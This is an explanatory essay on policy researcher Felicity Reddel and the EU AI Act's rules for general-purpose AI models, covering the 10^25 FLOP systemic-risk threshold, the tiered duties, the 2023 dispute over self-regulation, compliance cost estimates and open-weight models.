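# Felicity Reddel on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

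## Felicity Reddel's work and the law she worked on

Felicity Reddel is a technology policy researcher who worked on the European Union's AI Act in 2023, while legislators were negotiating its rules for general-purpose AI. During the negotiations she worked at The Future Society (TFS), a nonprofit think tank that works on AI governance. By February 2024 she had moved to the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a Brussels think tank since renamed the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs AI that companies sell or use in the EU. A general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind ChatGPT, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products.

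Little of her writing on the Act appears under her name. The two organisations' positions are easier to trace, and they concern questions the negotiators had to settle: which models should face the strictest requirements, whether companies could write their own rules, and who would check compliance.

### Career

Reddel came to policy from a technical background. FOSDEM's *Felicity Reddel* (2024), her speaker page for a Brussels conference of open-source developers, lists a bachelor's degree in AI and an internship in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) at the software company Adobe. She then did a master's degree in Engineering and Policy Analysis, with a stint at the Dutch Ministry of the Interior.

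The Centre for Future Generations' *Felicity Reddel*, an undated staff profile, adds that she worked on technology policy projects at the ministry and specialises in computational modelling, and it mentions agent-based models and system dynamics. An agent-based model simulates many actors that each follow their own rules, and the analyst studies the combined effect of their interactions. System dynamics models quantities that accumulate, drain and feed back on one another over time. She uses both methods to support decisions under "deep uncertainty", where decision-makers cannot agree on how likely the outcomes are, or even on which outcomes are possible. Legislators were arguably in a similar position when they wrote rules for models that did not exist yet.

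At TFS she led the Reflection Group on General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models. In the 2023 negotiations, "foundation model" meant much the same as "general-purpose AI model". She also researched the Act's enforcement and the AI Office, which was then still planned and is now the European Commission body that supervises the companies developing these models. CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, has the same biography word for word, so the two pages count as one source. Neither lists the group's members or publications.

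Her next job was in foresight, which means working through several possible futures so that a policy does not depend on one forecast coming true. Her profile at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists her as a Foresight Analyst working on advanced AI and neurotechnology. CFG's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as a "think and do tank" that tries to help policymakers anticipate rapid technological change. Two philanthropic foundations provided its first funding, and it refuses primary funding from governments and companies. This matters a little when reading its positions on AI regulation, because the regulated companies do not pay for them.

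It is unconfirmed whether Reddel still works at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). CFG's site carried her profile in April 2026. Its staff page from October 2026 and another page from September do not list her, but this is weak evidence that she has left, because both lists are short and also omit the chief executive, Thomas Lingard, who signed the annual report in July 2026. Her post may also have changed. CFG merged its foresight work into its four technology programmes during 2025, so the foresight team named in her profile may no longer be separate.

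### What is hers and what is her employers'

According to her biographies, Reddel's work on the AI Act included leading the Reflection Group and researching enforcement and the AI Office. This shows her subject and seniority, but not whether she wrote any particular TFS paper or agreed with all of it. Several people usually contribute to a think tank's position, and the person who leads a working group may have drafted all of it or only chaired the meetings. The recommendations TFS made in 2023, including its proposal for three tiers of duties, are therefore TFS's and not necessarily hers. They are good evidence of what TFS argued while she led its work on the subject, but weaker evidence of her own views.

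The signed work from her time at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is on other subjects. CFG's 2025 report *Beyond the AI hype* examines whether AI is likely to transform society on the scale that some experts expect. A companion document credits the report to D. Janků, F. Reddel, J. Graabak and M. Reddel. "F. Reddel" is presumably Felicity, and "M. Reddel" is Max Reddel, who led CFG's advanced AI programme.

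*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios running from a plateau in progress to a take-off, is probably the best-known foresight work on AI from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). It is clearly within Reddel's field, but Bengüsu Özcan, Daan Juijn, Jakob Graabak and Sam Bogerd wrote it, and the acknowledgements do not mention her. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* (2025) is also best treated as CFG's position rather than hers. In it, CFG asked the EU to test its social, education and tax policies against a scenario in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years.

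### Why a law about purposes had trouble with general-purpose models

The Commission designed the AI Act as product safety law, which sets requirements for a product based on what could go wrong in its intended use. The Act therefore sorts uses of AI into four categories. It prohibits some, such as social scoring, and places most of its requirements on high-risk uses. Limited-risk uses carry transparency duties, and the rest carry no specific duties.

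Much of this sorting depends on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider intends for it. The provider is the company or body that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. A program for ranking job applicants is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among the sensitive uses, while a spam filter is not high-risk, even if the two share much of their code.

This was a sensible approach for the AI of the time. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain why in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, which discusses the law alongside the technical history. In the older kind of machine learning, developers trained a model on labelled examples of one task, and a new task required a new dataset and a new model. Models could be extremely specialised. For example, one that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did significantly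 worse on similar scans from another. The developer of such a model knows what it is for.

The tie weakened in the 2010s, when developers began to train a model on a large dataset for one task and then adjust it for others. It mostly disappeared with the foundation models of the 2020s. Gstrein and colleagues, following earlier work by Bommasani and colleagues, single out two properties of these models. The first is "emergence": a model's behaviour arises from what it learns from its training data rather than being explicitly built in. The second is "homogenisation": one generic model can serve many applications that once each needed a separate model.

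Homogenisation and emergence both make it hard to regulate a model by its purpose. Homogenisation leaves the provider with no single purpose to declare, and emergence means the provider may not even be able to list in advance what the model can do. Gstrein and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model is by definition not limited to a specific purpose, so the law has no specific purpose on which to base a risk category.

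A legislator who tries to apply the four categories anyway has two options. The first is to call a model high-risk whenever somebody could put it to a high-risk use, but that would include almost every general-purpose model, even those that people use only to tidy up their emails. The second is to wait until a downstream developer, a company that builds a product on another company's model, gives the model a definite purpose, and to place the duties on that developer. But the downstream developer did not choose the training data and often cannot inspect it. If the model has learned a bias against some group of applicants, the company selling a recruitment tool built on it is legally responsible for a fault that it may be unable to find or fix.

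A test of intended purpose also overlooks capabilities that people can misuse, such as writing phishing emails, because no provider intends its model to be used that way. Gstrein and colleagues draw on a report by Maham and Küspert to divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three kinds. The first is misuse, and the second is unreliability, as when lawyers in the United States and South Africa filed court papers citing cases that a language model had made up. The third, which Maham and Küspert call systemic risk, is the concentration of power in a few rich companies and the social disruption that may follow.

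The Act also uses the phrase "systemic risk", but there it means a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company's market power alone does not create such a risk.

The European Parliament responded by looking at the whole chain from model to product. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, called this a "holistic value chain" perspective. Providers would test and document their models early, whatever the eventual application, so that problems such as language bias could be found before they spread to hundreds of products. The final Act keeps the four categories for uses and adds separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, with further duties where a model poses systemic risk. It identifies those models largely by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them,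 measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Parliament's draft defined both foundation models and general-purpose AI systems. The final text drops the term "foundation model" and distinguishes general-purpose AI models from general-purpose AI systems. A general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A general-purpose AI system is a product based on such a model that itself serves a variety of purposes, such as a chatbot. Gstrein and colleagues think these definitions will need more interpretation, and suspect that legislators accepted them because they are flexible. Their suspicion seems right, because people who disagree about the details can all vote for words like "significant" and "wide range" and leave whoever enforces the law to decide which models qualify.

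### From the 2021 proposal to late 2026

The Commission's proposal, published on 21 April 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Its text covered "general purpose AI systems" but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements should apply to them.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and the question the Council had chosen to postpone became one of the most contested in the legislation. Parliament adopted its text on 14 June 2023. Gstrein and colleagues describe it as the first version to take full account of general-purpose AI, and it also gave more weight to fundamental rights than the Commission's proposal had.

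The trilogue, the closing negotiation of an EU law between Parliament, Council and Commission, ran through the autumn of 2023. Several governments, including France, Germany and Italy, resisted Parliament's approach, and in November the argument over foundation models put the deal in doubt. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, after a 36-hour session. Reddel worked at TFS during these months, when an outside organisation could still hope to change the text.

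She was at ICFG by the time of the formal votes. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Its provisions took effect in stages. The prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025. The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties for general-purpose models, came out in July 2025. Those duties applied from 2 August 2025.

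The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for the Act to apply in full and for the Commission to gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Those providers had legal duties for a year before they could be fined. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would amend this timetable. Its main proposal for the AI Act was to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. It did not propose to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which had already applied for three months. The rules Reddel worked on were the last part legislators added to the Act, but they took effect before most of the framework the Commission proposed in 2021.

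## Tiers of obligations and the compute threshold

The Future Society (TFS) argued for stricter duties on the most advanced general-purpose models in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, a blueprint it published on 27 September 2023, ten weeks before the political agreement. The blueprint draws on two years of research. TFS's page for it names Nick Moës and Frank Ryan as the team and does not mention Reddel.

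### Three tiers

TFS identified seven challenges that arise mostly with general-purpose and generative AI, including generalisation, misuse and the concentration of power. TFS thought most existing definitions conflated generative AI, foundation models and general-purpose AI. It wanted to distinguish general-purpose models from the generative AI systems that companies build on them, so that each would have proportionate obligations.

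The blueprint has three tiers. Providers of Type-II models (the cutting edge) would comply with the full list of requirements, providers of Type-I models (ordinary general-purpose models) with part of it, and providers of generative AI systems with a smaller part still.

TFS estimated that more than 400 providers made generative AI systems, about 14 made Type-I models and about 10 made Type-II models. Six companies made both types of model, so roughly 18 companies were developing general-purpose models. If the heaviest duties fall on only about ten companies, legislators can make those duties demanding without burdening the several hundred other providers.

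TFS separated the tiers by the generality of a model's capabilities, which it said predicts risk "quite well". This is plausible, since a model that can do more things can also do more harmful things, and its provider will find it harder to anticipate them all. But a narrow model that designs biological molecules could also be dangerous, and rules for general-purpose models would not cover it.

Generality is hard to measure, so TFS proposed training compute as a stand-in until better metrics became available. It chose compute because providers already know how much they use and can predict it in advance, since it is a major part of their costs. TFS expected regulators to update the measure over time.

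### The rule in the Act

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission with amendments up to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

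A provider has more duties if its model crosses the compute threshold. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and most must also document the model for regulators and downstream developers. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

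Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will handle such arguments. They do not bind providers but show how the Commission intends to enforce the law. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. Its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine now that the rules are enforceable, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

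The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
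- the number of registered users, with a presumption of high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access

The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

Both the Act and the blueprint separate models from the products built on them, give the most advanced models extra duties on top of a basic set, and treat compute as a provisional measure. But the Act has no separate tier for generative AI systems, which carry transparency duties and face heavier requirements only if their use is high-risk. TFS sorted models by generality, whereas the Act uses generality to decide whether something is a general-purpose model and then sorts by capability. Because the Commission can take user numbers into account, a very widely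 used model of middling ability could in principle join the top class.

These similarities do not show that TFS influenced the law. By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing their own tiers, with common requirements for all foundation models and extra ones for "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google described and opposed that plan in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). Gulf News compared the approach to the EU's Digital Services Act, which reserves its strictest controls for the largest platforms, so the negotiators had a precedent in EU law apart from TFS's paper.

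### Working out a model's compute

For a common kind of large language model, the Commission's guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two to make a prediction, and the training algorithm uses about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Repeated data counts each time, so 61 billion tokens used 164 times count as about 10 trillion.

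Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The table compares it with two other models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below the line, at 63% of it |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Just above |
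| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly four times the line |

The first two models are the same size, but the second crosses the threshold because its provider trained it on more text. If a company released all three under a free and open-source licence, it could be exempt from most of the documentation duties for the first, but not for the other two. The Commission's conditions for this exemption are fairly strict. For example, a licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users does not qualify.

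Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. In one example, the Commission takes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training uses half of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in just over three weeks.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may be slightly over the threshold. This imprecision matters less because the Commission can still designate a model just below the threshold, and the provider of a model just above it can contest the presumption.

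The guidelines also set a much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. It makes exceptions for narrow models, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but prefers it for now because it combines model size and data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

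### Google's case for testing capabilities

Google did not think compute was good enough even as a proxy. In its paper, Google accepted that larger models tend to be more capable, but only if the architecture, training algorithm and dataset stay the same. In practice, developers change all of these. Google cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B, which performed surprisingly well for their small size, as well as models that learn from the behaviour of larger ones.

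Google also gave the example of two models trained with the same amount of compute. One provider checks its data for bias, tests the model continuously and keeps evaluating it after release, while the other does much less. The first model is safer, but both fall on the same side of a compute threshold.

I don't think this second argument works against the Act, because the threshold determines which providers must do safety work and does not measure how well they have done it. If careful testing took a model out of the top class, its provider would no longer be legally required to keep testing. The Commission takes the same view in its guidelines and refuses to accept safety measures as a reason to exclude a model. Google itself noted that some ways of releasing a model may let people remove its safety filters.

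Google's point about efficiency is stronger. It wanted regulators to evaluate what models can do, and compared this to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how manufacturers build them. But it conceded that such evaluations were "not commonly established or defined", and that capability is not the same as risk. Nearly two years later, the Commission still described the field of external evaluators as developing, and said their methods might be inconsistent.

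A crash test also requires a finished car, whereas a provider can estimate compute before training starts. The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run, and they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. An early estimate is useful for managing risks during development as well as after release.

The final Act uses both measures. Compute raises the presumption, and evidence about capabilities can rebut it. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the test. Google's other proposals were less successful. It wanted the rules for general-purpose AI to cover only high-risk applications, which would have brought back the problem of regulating a model by its purpose. It also wanted voluntary codes to determine which advanced models were in scope and what their providers should do. This was part of the wider dispute over self-regulation that November.

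### Carey's objection to "systemic risk"

Google disputed the measurement, while *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) disputes the category of "systemic risk" itself. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that legislators used the term as a proxy for their uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do. In finance, systemic risk refers to failures that spread from one institution to others, as in the well-documented 2008 crisis. The Act extends the term to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, where many of the harms are still speculative.

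Carey also finds the definition circular. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so their meaning changes whenever the best models improve. The threshold does not help, in Carey's view, because 10^25 FLOP tells a provider nothing about which harms to prevent. Borrowing a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Carey calls it an "empty formula-like obscurity". It may also suggest that models below the line are safe, when a smaller model could do serious damage in critical infrastructure. (Carey describes the threshold as a rate per second, but it is a total. The slip does not affect the argument.)

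The infrastructure example counts only weakly against the Act, which deals with dangerous uses through its high-risk category. Carey also goes too far in saying that the threshold provides no certainty. A provider can calculate its compute before training, but a phrase like "high impact capabilities" gives it nothing to calculate. The threshold doesn't specify what a provider must prevent, but the Act leaves that to the duties themselves and to the Code of Practice. Carey replies that the companies that create the risks then help to define them, which is a fair concern about how the Code was developed.

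The circularity is harder to answer, and so is the regulatory "blind spot" Carey describes between models and systems. Suppose a company builds a general assistant on a model with systemic risk. The model's provider has extensive duties, but the company may have only transparency duties for the assistant, even though people encounter the model's risks through the assistant. Carey acknowledges that extending the provider's duties to such companies could overburden small ones. TFS separated models from systems for much the same reason, so its blueprint would face a similar problem.

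Critics also complain more generally that the Act no longer follows its own risk-based method. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), calls the category of general-purpose models inconsistent with that method, and Google had said something similar about tiers. This description is largely right. The European Parliament's research service, in *AI Act* (2025), also says the law regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. But the critics' preferred alternative would still have to deal with models that have no single intended purpose.

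### Cheaper training and later gains in capability

Carey reports that around 25 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, all from private companies. TFS's estimate of ten Type-II providers is not comparable, because one company can have several models. The number of models above the threshold has probably grown since. Carey cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest models exceed becomes an ordinary amount of compute within a few years.

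The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 FLOP in the text of July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act. It is not obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower it. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. But the Act aims at the most advanced models, and these use ever more compute, which favors raising it. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission said that the set of models with systemic risk may change with the state of the art and as society adapts. If it raises the threshold, some models will no longer be classed as having systemic risk, although they are as capable as before. That is easy to justify if society has adapted to them, and hard otherwise.

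Capability gained after the main training run is a partly separate problem. The Commission counts later training by the same provider toward the threshold, along with compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data. A provider whose model starts at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if it spent another 4 × 10^24 on fine-tuning. When a different company modifies a model, the Commission normally treats that company as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach this level.

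Some performance gains do not raise the count of training compute. Carey points out that developers can use more compute when a model answers questions, which may improve its performance without more training. Access to better tools can have a similar effect.

Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the outputs of a larger one, leaves another gap because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating them takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the smaller model's total to 7.1 × 10^24. This total is below the threshold, even though the larger model's training compute was nearly four times the threshold.

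The Commission can designate a highly capable model that falls below the compute thresholds, and Annex XIII lets it consider benchmarks, autonomy and tools when it does. But the guidelines currently tie the duty to notify to those thresholds, so the Commission may have to discover such a model without the provider's help. The Commission is also looking for better ways to classify models, and its Joint Research Centre published *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), edited by Fernández Llorca and Gómez.

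## Binding rules or self-regulation for foundation models

Google had wanted voluntary codes to determine what providers of advanced models should do. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed codes for every foundation model, in place of nearly all the duties Parliament had drafted. The three governments turned against those duties at a Council working group meeting on 9 November, which Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* attributes this change to pressure from national AI companies. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, names two of them, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France.

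The governments set out their alternative about a week later in a non-paper, an informal negotiating document with no legal force. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could follow principles that the G7 countries were developing. The only mandatory element was a model card, which describes how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. Its contents would follow developers' own best practices.

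A public body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report developers who broke a code. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up a system of sanctions after assessing its impact.

Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), by two advocates of open-source AI, calls "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. But the phrase does describe the plan, since the law would have required a model card and left most of the rest to companies.

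The plan would have replaced Article 28b of Parliament's draft, which The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) reprints in an appendix. Article 28b placed the same basic duties on every provider of a foundation model, and a few more on providers of generative AI. Parliament's draft also included fines, as Stanford researchers Bommasani, Hau and colleagues note in their comparison of the drafts, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*.

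| Subject | Parliament's draft (June 2023) | The three governments' plan (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Report bias studies and security tests on the model card |
| Training data | Check the sources for suitability and bias | No separate duty |
| Performance and safety | Reach appropriate levels throughout the model's life, with independent experts involved in testing | Describe capabilities and limits on the card |
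| Downstream developers | Extensive technical documentation and clear instructions | The card |
| Quality management and registration in an EU database | Compulsory | No duty |
| Fines | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million | None at first |

A Parliament official called the plan a "declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Some critics made the plan sound weaker than it was. Bareis, for example, wrote that there would be no external check, but a public body could have checked the model cards. Still, nobody outside the company would have had to test the model itself.

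### Harms that start in the model

The case for binding duties starts from the premise that some harms originate in the model rather than in the product built on it. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives the example of biased training data, which make discriminatory outputs more likely whatever the product's developer does. A model may also be able to give instructions for writing malware or spreading a pathogen before anyone has built a product on it.

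The three governments objected that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications, not the technology itself. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023), a letter from representatives of Europe's digital industry, also asked legislators to focus on high-risk uses, "not specific technologies". The objection persisted after the negotiations. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, describes the Act's compute thresholds as a significant shift away from technological neutrality and doubts that compute is a sufficient or even necessary measure of risk.

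This argument works better against compute thresholds than against duties on models in general. A duty to test a model for bias can apply regardless of how the developer built the model. The governments had also accepted part of the premise, since they wanted their codes to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", which makes sense only if some of the danger is in the model.

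The second premise, that downstream developers cannot correct such faults, is slightly too strong. The Future of Life Institute itself accepts that they can reduce factual mistakes. But the best evidence that downstream developers need help comes from an opponent of strict rules. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, backed the three governments but still warned that downstream companies without proper documentation face a liability risk they cannot manage. Large model developers could offer to cover their customers' legal claims, but smaller European ones probably could not and might lose customers as a result. The association therefore asked for a defined list of minimum requirements for model developers, which goes well beyond self-regulation.

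DIGITALEUROPE preferred to let companies share information and divide the responsibilities among themselves. Two companies of similar size might manage this, but a start-up that rents access to a large provider's model has little bargaining power. Model cards would not have helped it much either. The Future of Life Institute points out that they were already widely used and that model developers write them from their own assessments. A downstream developer can learn about a fault from a good card, but someone with access to the model and its training data still has to fix it.

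### Codes without penalties

A voluntary code carries no penalty, so a company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute cites the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. X, formerly Twitter, left that code, and the Commission could not stop it.

The governments had a reasonable answer to this. They opposed putting "un-tested norms" into law, and some of Parliament's norms were untested. Article 28b required appropriate levels of "interpretability" and "corrigibility", roughly how far people can understand a model's workings and correct its behaviour. TFS acknowledged that no technical standards existed for the article. A code is easier to revise than a regulation, and the governments had left room for sanctions later.

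Sanctions would have taken a long time to arrive, however, because the EU would first have needed an observation period, a record of repeated breaches, an impact assessment and then, presumably, new legislation. The AI Act had already taken more than two and a half years. The promised sanctions also covered only breaches of transparency, so a developer that honestly reported poor safety testing would not have faced them.

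Bad publicity can also work as a penalty, and the governments wanted the authority to publish suspected violations. But customers can only punish a provider if they can switch to another, and the Future of Life Institute doubted that they could in such a concentrated market.

Experts made similar arguments in an open letter of 26 November to the leaders of France, Italy and Germany, as Euronews (2023) reported. Parliament's negotiators still wanted binding rules but offered a compromise, described by Open Future, under which all general-purpose models would face basic transparency requirements. Only those with systemic risk would face binding duties on testing, cybersecurity and environmental standards. Research and prototypes would be exempt.

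### The burden on start-ups

Advocates of binding rules also argued that few companies would bear the burden. This was true of the compromise, but Article 28b applied to every provider of a foundation model. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the economics think tank Bruegel, warned that applying every obligation in full to small providers might hinder innovation and strengthen the companies already ahead.

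DIGITALEUROPE feared that the EU would regulate its new AI companies "out of existence". Citing the Commission's data, it said a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market. But that figure is for products and is little evidence of what rules for models would cost. If anything, it is a reason to move some of the compliance work to the model's provider, who can do it once for many customers.

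In December, days before the final trilogue, TFS published its own estimate of what a provider would spend on evaluations, documentation and quality management beyond its existing practice. It based the estimate on Article 28b, which it took to be the strictest version under negotiation. Its assumptions were mostly cautious: five extra staff for at least three months, San Francisco salaries, and an allowance for failing the first external evaluation.

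For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the cost is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the total investment. For one trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of a much larger investment. TFS counted six companies with models above 10^24 FLOP. It recommended stricter binding requirements at that level than the negotiators were then discussing, and was confident that the requirements would not hinder innovation.

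The estimate is persuasive for large providers. TFS did not count the cost of checking training data, delaying a launch or retraining a model that fails its tests, but even several times the estimated amount would be small compared with the €457 million TFS estimated it cost to build GPT-4.

It is much less persuasive for start-ups. TFS based its payroll figure on OpenAI's spending and assumed about €41 million for every model, which is two-thirds of the investment at 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a start-up with a payroll of €4 million trains a model with 10^23 FLOP. By TFS's method, its hardware and energy would cost about €1.9 million, and compliance would cost roughly €730,000, more than a tenth of the total. Documentation and quality management alone cost €360,000 whatever the size of the model. DIGITALEUROPE's complaint was therefore fair as a criticism of Article 28b, and tiers were the obvious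 remedy.

But industry objected to tiers as well. DIGITALEUROPE said that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable", and the German AI Association saw no criterion that was clear and durable enough. Accepting both objections would rule out any binding rule, because a rule must either cover everyone or draw a line somewhere. Training compute is a crude threshold, but it spares most start-ups, so it is better for them than having no threshold.

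The three governments also opposed a two-tier approach, for a different reason. The Decoder reported their concern that if the rules covered only the big, mainly American providers, customers would trust smaller European ones less. This may well be right, but it is in tension with the claim that regulation would harm those European companies, because if customers prefer a regulated provider, being regulated has some commercial value.

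### ICFG's article and Reddel's own position

ICFG, which Reddel had joined by February 2024, also defended Article 28b. The Centre for Future Generations' undated *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* must come from late November or early December 2023, because it discusses both the three governments' plan and the dismissal and rehiring of OpenAI's leaders. It mainly argues that the plan misplaced the regulatory burden, because everyday applications and small businesses would face government rules while the few companies able to build the most powerful models would regulate themselves.

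ICFG used the events at OpenAI to show how fragile a company's internal governance can be. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, because new management can drop them. But ICFG wrongly described Article 28b as a tiered approach with more scrutiny for larger models. Parliament's text treated all providers alike, and the tiers came from a later compromise by Spain, which was chairing the Council.

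The article is unsigned, and nothing connects it with Reddel in particular. TFS does not credit her in its cost analysis either. Both represent positions of organisations she worked for around that time, and it is unclear exactly when she moved from one to the other. She does not seem to have published a statement of her own during these weeks. The nearest thing is a panel discussion two months later on openly released models.

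### Openly released models

Openly released models are a hard case for both sides. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, lets anyone run and modify it. Independent developers often release models this way with little money, and Article 28b made no exception for them. Open Future said they would find the article's duties impossible to fulfil. In July 2023, Open Future had joined Hugging Face, GitHub and others in proposing basic documentation for all foundation models, and further duties only for models that better-resourced organisations deploy at scale.

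Self-regulation is weak for open-weight models, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards and have no reason to follow the original developer's code of conduct.

Reddel discussed this problem in Brussels on 4 February 2024. FOSDEM's *Reducing the risks of open source AI models and optimizing upsides* lists her as a panellist with Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute and Jonathan Claybrough of the European Network for AI Safety. The panellists' references to one another show which of the main answers are hers.

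She said that open release can speed up innovation and spread access, but she had two concerns about increasingly capable models. Malicious people can modify the weights and use them to run scams, make sexual content without consent, carry out cyberattacks or produce harmful substances. And once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, roll it back or shut it down.

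Reddel thought that open models needed few special rules, since most of the requirements for closed models could also apply to them, although a developer who keeps the weights private can comply more easily. She wanted the requirements to focus on the most advanced models, and compared this with the Act's tiers. She suggested restricted access for vetted researchers from universities, civil society and the open-source community instead of full release, so that more people could look for faults without everyone having the weights.

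An audience member asked about the opposite danger, that powerful companies might develop AI in secret. Reddel agreed that this was a risk but thought vetted access was a safer remedy than forcing companies to publish everything. She also objected to treating openness as all or nothing, because a developer can release some parts of a system and withhold others.

Claybrough put more weight on the benefits of openness for narrow models, such as those that only classify images. Tsalidis worried more about responsibility. When a company releases a model openly, she said, its terms tend to pass liability to downstream developers, while the company may withhold information they need to make the model safe. The German AI Association had described the same problem, and open release alone does not solve it.

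The Act is close to Reddel's position on which models matter most. Its exemption for open-source models does not cover those that pose systemic risk. In August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models that met the compute criterion, according to estimates by Epoch AI. One was Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights Meta had published. Another was Mistral Large, so the stricter rules also covered one of the European companies that had lobbied against them.

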